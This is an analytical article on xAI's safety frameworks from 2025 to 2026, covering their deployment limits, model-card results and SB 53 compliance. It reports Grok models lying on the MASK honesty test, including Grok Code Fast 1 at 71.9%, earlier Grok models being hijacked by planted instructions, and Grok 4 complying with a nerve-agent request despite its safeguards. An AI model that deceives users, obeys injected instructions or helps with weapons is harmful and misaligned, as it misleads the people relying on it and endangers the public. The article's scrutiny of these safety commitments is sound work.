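The August framework, as worded, covered Grok 3. xAI had dropped the exemption for models in development and now referred to "AI models such as Grok", and Grok 3 was still in service. But the company does not appear to have published any safety test of Grok 3, then or since. It also replaced the draft's placeholders with two actual limits, and about a week later it released a model that exceeded one of them.

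### Two limits instead of a table of placeholders

In August, xAI set two "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test. xAI wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and keeps them private, so outsiders cannot run that test.

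The limit on restricted questions is more sensible than the draft's sample ceilings because it applies to the answers a model gives. A model can contain a great deal of virology knowledge and still pass if it leaves the dangerous parts out of its answers. xAI also consulted SecureBio, the US standards agency NIST and others to identify five critical steps in developing a biological or chemical weapon. It uses AI filters to detect those topics in conversations and block the answers.

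xAI kept most of the draft's benchmarks as measurements but attached no limits to them, and wrote that it planned to add more thresholds. Hacking, which had two sample ceilings in the draft, now had none. xAI relied instead on its "basic refusal policy", which tells models to decline requests that show clear criminal intent. It argued that this was enough because outside testers had found its models weaker than a human professional at realistic hacking tasks.

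The August 2025 framework dropped the tests of a model's "utility functions", along with the sample limits on power-seeking and resistance to correction. It added a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but set no limit for it. That is a poor exchange in a section on loss of control, because a model that resists correction is much closer to the danger than one that flatters. Dropping the utility-function tests may matter little in practice. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought they were no better than MASK as a guide to whether a model is safe.

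### From "would" to "may"

xAI had written in February that if it learned of an imminent threat it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. The August wording is "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify". The company made the same change to cutting off accounts, shutting a system down and investigating afterwards.

Some discretion over calling the police is reasonable, since a company will get false alarms. The shutdown clause is harder to defend, because it applies only once xAI has judged that leaving a system on would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

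xAI also dropped the draft's explicit promises to conduct red-teaming and to publish material changes to benchmarks or thresholds, although it wrote that it continually tests its models against attacks. It removed the sentence that called safeguards adequate "only if" a model stayed within the thresholds. In the August version, the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Stein-Perlman, summarized the passage on releases as "we may do various things depending on the situation."

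xAI kept the exception for readily available information, which it had added on 20 February, and extended the exemption for vetted users to "large enterprise customers under contract".

A few changes instead strengthened the framework. xAI kept its example of a hacking-capable model that helps defenders more than attackers, but now wrote only of releasing it to "certain trusted parties". In February, xAI had said it intended to protect against theft by non-state actors, and in August it said this protection was already in place.

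Stein-Perlman did not believe the security claim. On the day xAI made it, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations, and a week later Musk said an engineer had taken xAI's entire code repository. Conversations and code are different from model weights, so neither incident disproves the claim. But outsiders can attack a company through its own staff, and xAI offered no audit or other evidence that it could stop them.

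### Grok 3 under the new wording

The August framework has no start date that would exclude older models. It refers to xAI's "publicly deployed models" and "current models", and Grok 3 was both. xAI could argue that the two limits apply only when it decides to deploy a model, and that it had made that decision for Grok 3 in February. But the framework refers to "maintaining" a low answer rate and a low dishonesty rate, which suggests that the limits still apply after release.

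Dropping the scope clause mattered more than outsiders could have known at the time. In December 2025, xAI listed when it had begun training each of its models, as a California law on training data requires. It gave "on or about September 2024" for both Grok 3 and Grok 4. By that account, Grok 4 was already in development when the draft came out, so the draft did not cover it either. The first model on the list with a later start date is Grok 4.1, which xAI began training in May 2025 and released in November, after the August framework had replaced the draft. If the dates are right, the draft did not govern the release of any model on the list.

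xAI's first model card came out on the same day as the August framework, and it was for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has no results for Grok 3. It does contain a remark that "previous generations of Grok" had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and were easy to hijack with planted instructions. xAI didn't name the models, but Grok 3 came immediately before Grok 4, so the remark very probably includes it. This is the nearest thing to a published safety finding on Grok 3, and it has no number attached.

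The card also reports a persuasion test in which Grok 4 tried to trick a version of Grok 3 mini into saying a secret codeword, and succeeded in 12% of games. In later cards, xAI used newer models for comparison. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares that model's results with those of Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

### What the Grok 4 card showed

xAI published the card six weeks after releasing Grok 4. With safeguards removed, the version for outside developers scored 60% on the text questions in VCT, the virology test, well over twice the average for human experts. xAI called the model's biology its "area of highest concern" and relied on filters and refusals to contain it. With those in place, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when xAI added common jailbreaks. But that set covered crime in general. xAI did not give a result for the restricted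 biology and chemistry questions, so readers could not tell whether Grok 4 had met the 1-in-20 limit.

Stein-Perlman tested the safeguards in the week after xAI announced them and found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for instructions on making a nerve agent, though it later stopped doing so. He also criticised the limit because xAI had not specified whether it applied to jailbreak attempts. A low average can be misleading, because a user needs only one jailbreak that works every time.

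Stein-Perlman pointed out that Grok 4's hacking scores exceeded the draft's sample thresholds by 13 percentage points on Cybench and 29 on WMDP-Cyber. He guessed that xAI might no longer regard such scores as evidence of danger. That position is defensible, but xAI did not explain what score, if any, would concern it.

The company relied instead on third-party testing, and the card's description of that testing changed soon after publication. The original version named the tester as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August without announcing the change or altering the card's date. It also deleted a paragraph on the institute's findings, which said that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. The reason for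 the deletion is unknown, but it may have been innocent, since the finding was hardly more embarrassing for xAI than for its rivals.

He objected mainly to the use of MASK as the limit for loss of control. In one of its questions, a model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Such questions are a useful measure of how readily a model will deceive people on an employer's behalf. But a model with hidden aims of its own could pass by answering them all truthfully.

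The 50% limit is also lenient. *The MASK Benchmark*, which introduced the test, puts the lying rate of leading models at 20% to 60%, so most of them would have passed. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, is one of the benchmark's creators. A model that lies less than half the time may not be honest the rest of the time, because it can also evade the question. Grok 2, for instance, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and evaded or had no clear belief in the rest. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases when it had a standing instruction from xAI to be honest.

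### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

xAI soon released a model that exceeded even this lenient limit. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, came out on 28 August, eight days after the framework, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) lists its lying rate on MASK as 71.9%.

xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but did not mention that it was also over the limit. It thought its safety training might be partly responsible, because this taught the model to answer anything that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. It gave two reasons for thinking the release safe. The model was for coding, and xAI did not expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It was also less capable than Grok 4 of helping with weapons or hacking.

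The claim about capability is true on every test that the two cards share:

| Test | Draft's sample ceiling | Grok 4 (API) | Grok Code Fast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (text questions) | 15% | 60% | 28.7% |
| WMDP-Bio | 65% | 87% | 72.0% |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% | 19.9% |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% | 22.5% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 50% | 79% | 62.1% |
| MASK (lying rate) | 50%, adopted as a limit in August | 43% | 71.9% |

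Critics replied that the limit on MASK had no exception for weak models or coding models, and the sentence that sets the limit does not contain one. The framework does keep the draft's looser passage about releases whose benefits outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark. xAI might have used that passage to justify the release, but it did not cite it or weigh any benefits, and argued only that the risk was low. On the most natural reading of the framework, xAI broke its own policy.

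The argument about coding is weak in any case. In the same card, xAI wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", so it ran most of the Grok 4 tests on it. A coding agent also reads files, edits them and runs commands, often with nobody checking each step. Gallagher argued that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater in such uses. The lying rate matters in coding too, because a programmer relies on the agent's account of what it has done.

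Later models stayed under the limit. Gallagher gives 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking (the article calls this an "honesty rate", but evidently means dishonesty). By April 2026, Grok 4.20 was down to 27% on a modified version of MASK. xAI thought the improvement might come from better instruction-following, which fits the criticism that the test measures obedience more than motives. The framework has no limit for AgentHarm, a test of AI agents in which Grok 4.20 complied with 30% of the explicitly malicious tasks, compared with the 14% xAI had reported for Grok 4.

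### From promise to legal duty

Stein-Perlman noticed the breach, and The Information reported it at the end of September 2025, the week California's governor signed Senate Bill 53. Stein-Perlman told the publication it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

SB 53 made large developers legally responsible for following their published frameworks. They must review the frameworks at least once a year and update them within 30 days of any material change, according to the National Law Review. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

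xAI published its next framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. xAI stated that it complied with SB 53 and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where xAI had earlier used more than one hundred deaths. It gave its risk owners the job of auditing whether staff followed the framework. Most of the rest is the August text, copied so directly that an old footnote and page number have ended up in the middle of a sentence. The two limits are the same. So is the plan to add more, which xAI had not acted on in four months.

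Grok Code Fast 1 remained available until 15 May 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. So for over four months, xAI offered a model whose published lying rate was far above the limit the company had promised in a document written for the law. xAI may have improved the model in the meantime, and it could argue that a small coding model is not one of the "frontier models" the law covers.

The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 is a much more thorough revision, and no later version appears to have replaced it. xAI based it on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and named four areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Some of it is firmer than anything xAI had published before. The company says it "will only proceed" with developing or releasing a model if it finds the risks acceptable, and it calls evaluations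 "a precondition for release". This is close to what it promised in Seoul two years earlier. xAI also removed the exception for readily available information and the passage about benefits outweighing risks.

The August 2025 framework also dropped the numbers. It mentions "risk tiers" and "safety margins" without defining them, and it names neither MASK nor the 1-in-20 limit. It also narrowed the trigger for heightened safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. Earlier versions applied these safeguards to requests with a foreseeable risk of serious harm, but the new one applies them to prompts that "demonstrate intent", which a careful user can avoid doing.

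| Version | Models covered | Numerical limits | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | Future models "not currently in development" | Placeholders | Planned within three months |
| August 2025 | "AI models such as Grok" | Under 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; under 1 in 2 lies on MASK | Continuous review, no date |
| December 2025 | xAI's models, "such as Grok" | The same two | As circumstances change, before major new capabilities and after incidents |
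| June 2026 | xAI's "frontier AI models, such as Grok" | None | Periodic review; full risk assessment of models at least yearly |

In commentary before the June revision, the Midas Project had listed xAI under "Ignoring the rules" and Anthropic, which had weakened its own policy, under "Changing the rules". xAI's revision illustrates a gap that Gallagher identified in the law, which does not stop a company from weakening a commitment that has become inconvenient. It is much harder to show that a company was wrong to judge a risk "acceptable" than to show that a model failed a 50% limit, as Grok Code Fast 1 did.

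The Midas Project had already run into this problem with OpenAI. In February 2026 it accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, and OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. The group's Tyler Johnston called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is" (Fortune, 2026).

The latest general assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, credits xAI and four competitors with fuller frameworks but finds that these have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. xAI still runs the MASK honesty test. It reported a result in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August 2026 and corrected it five days later, but its framework no longer sets a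 limit for the score.
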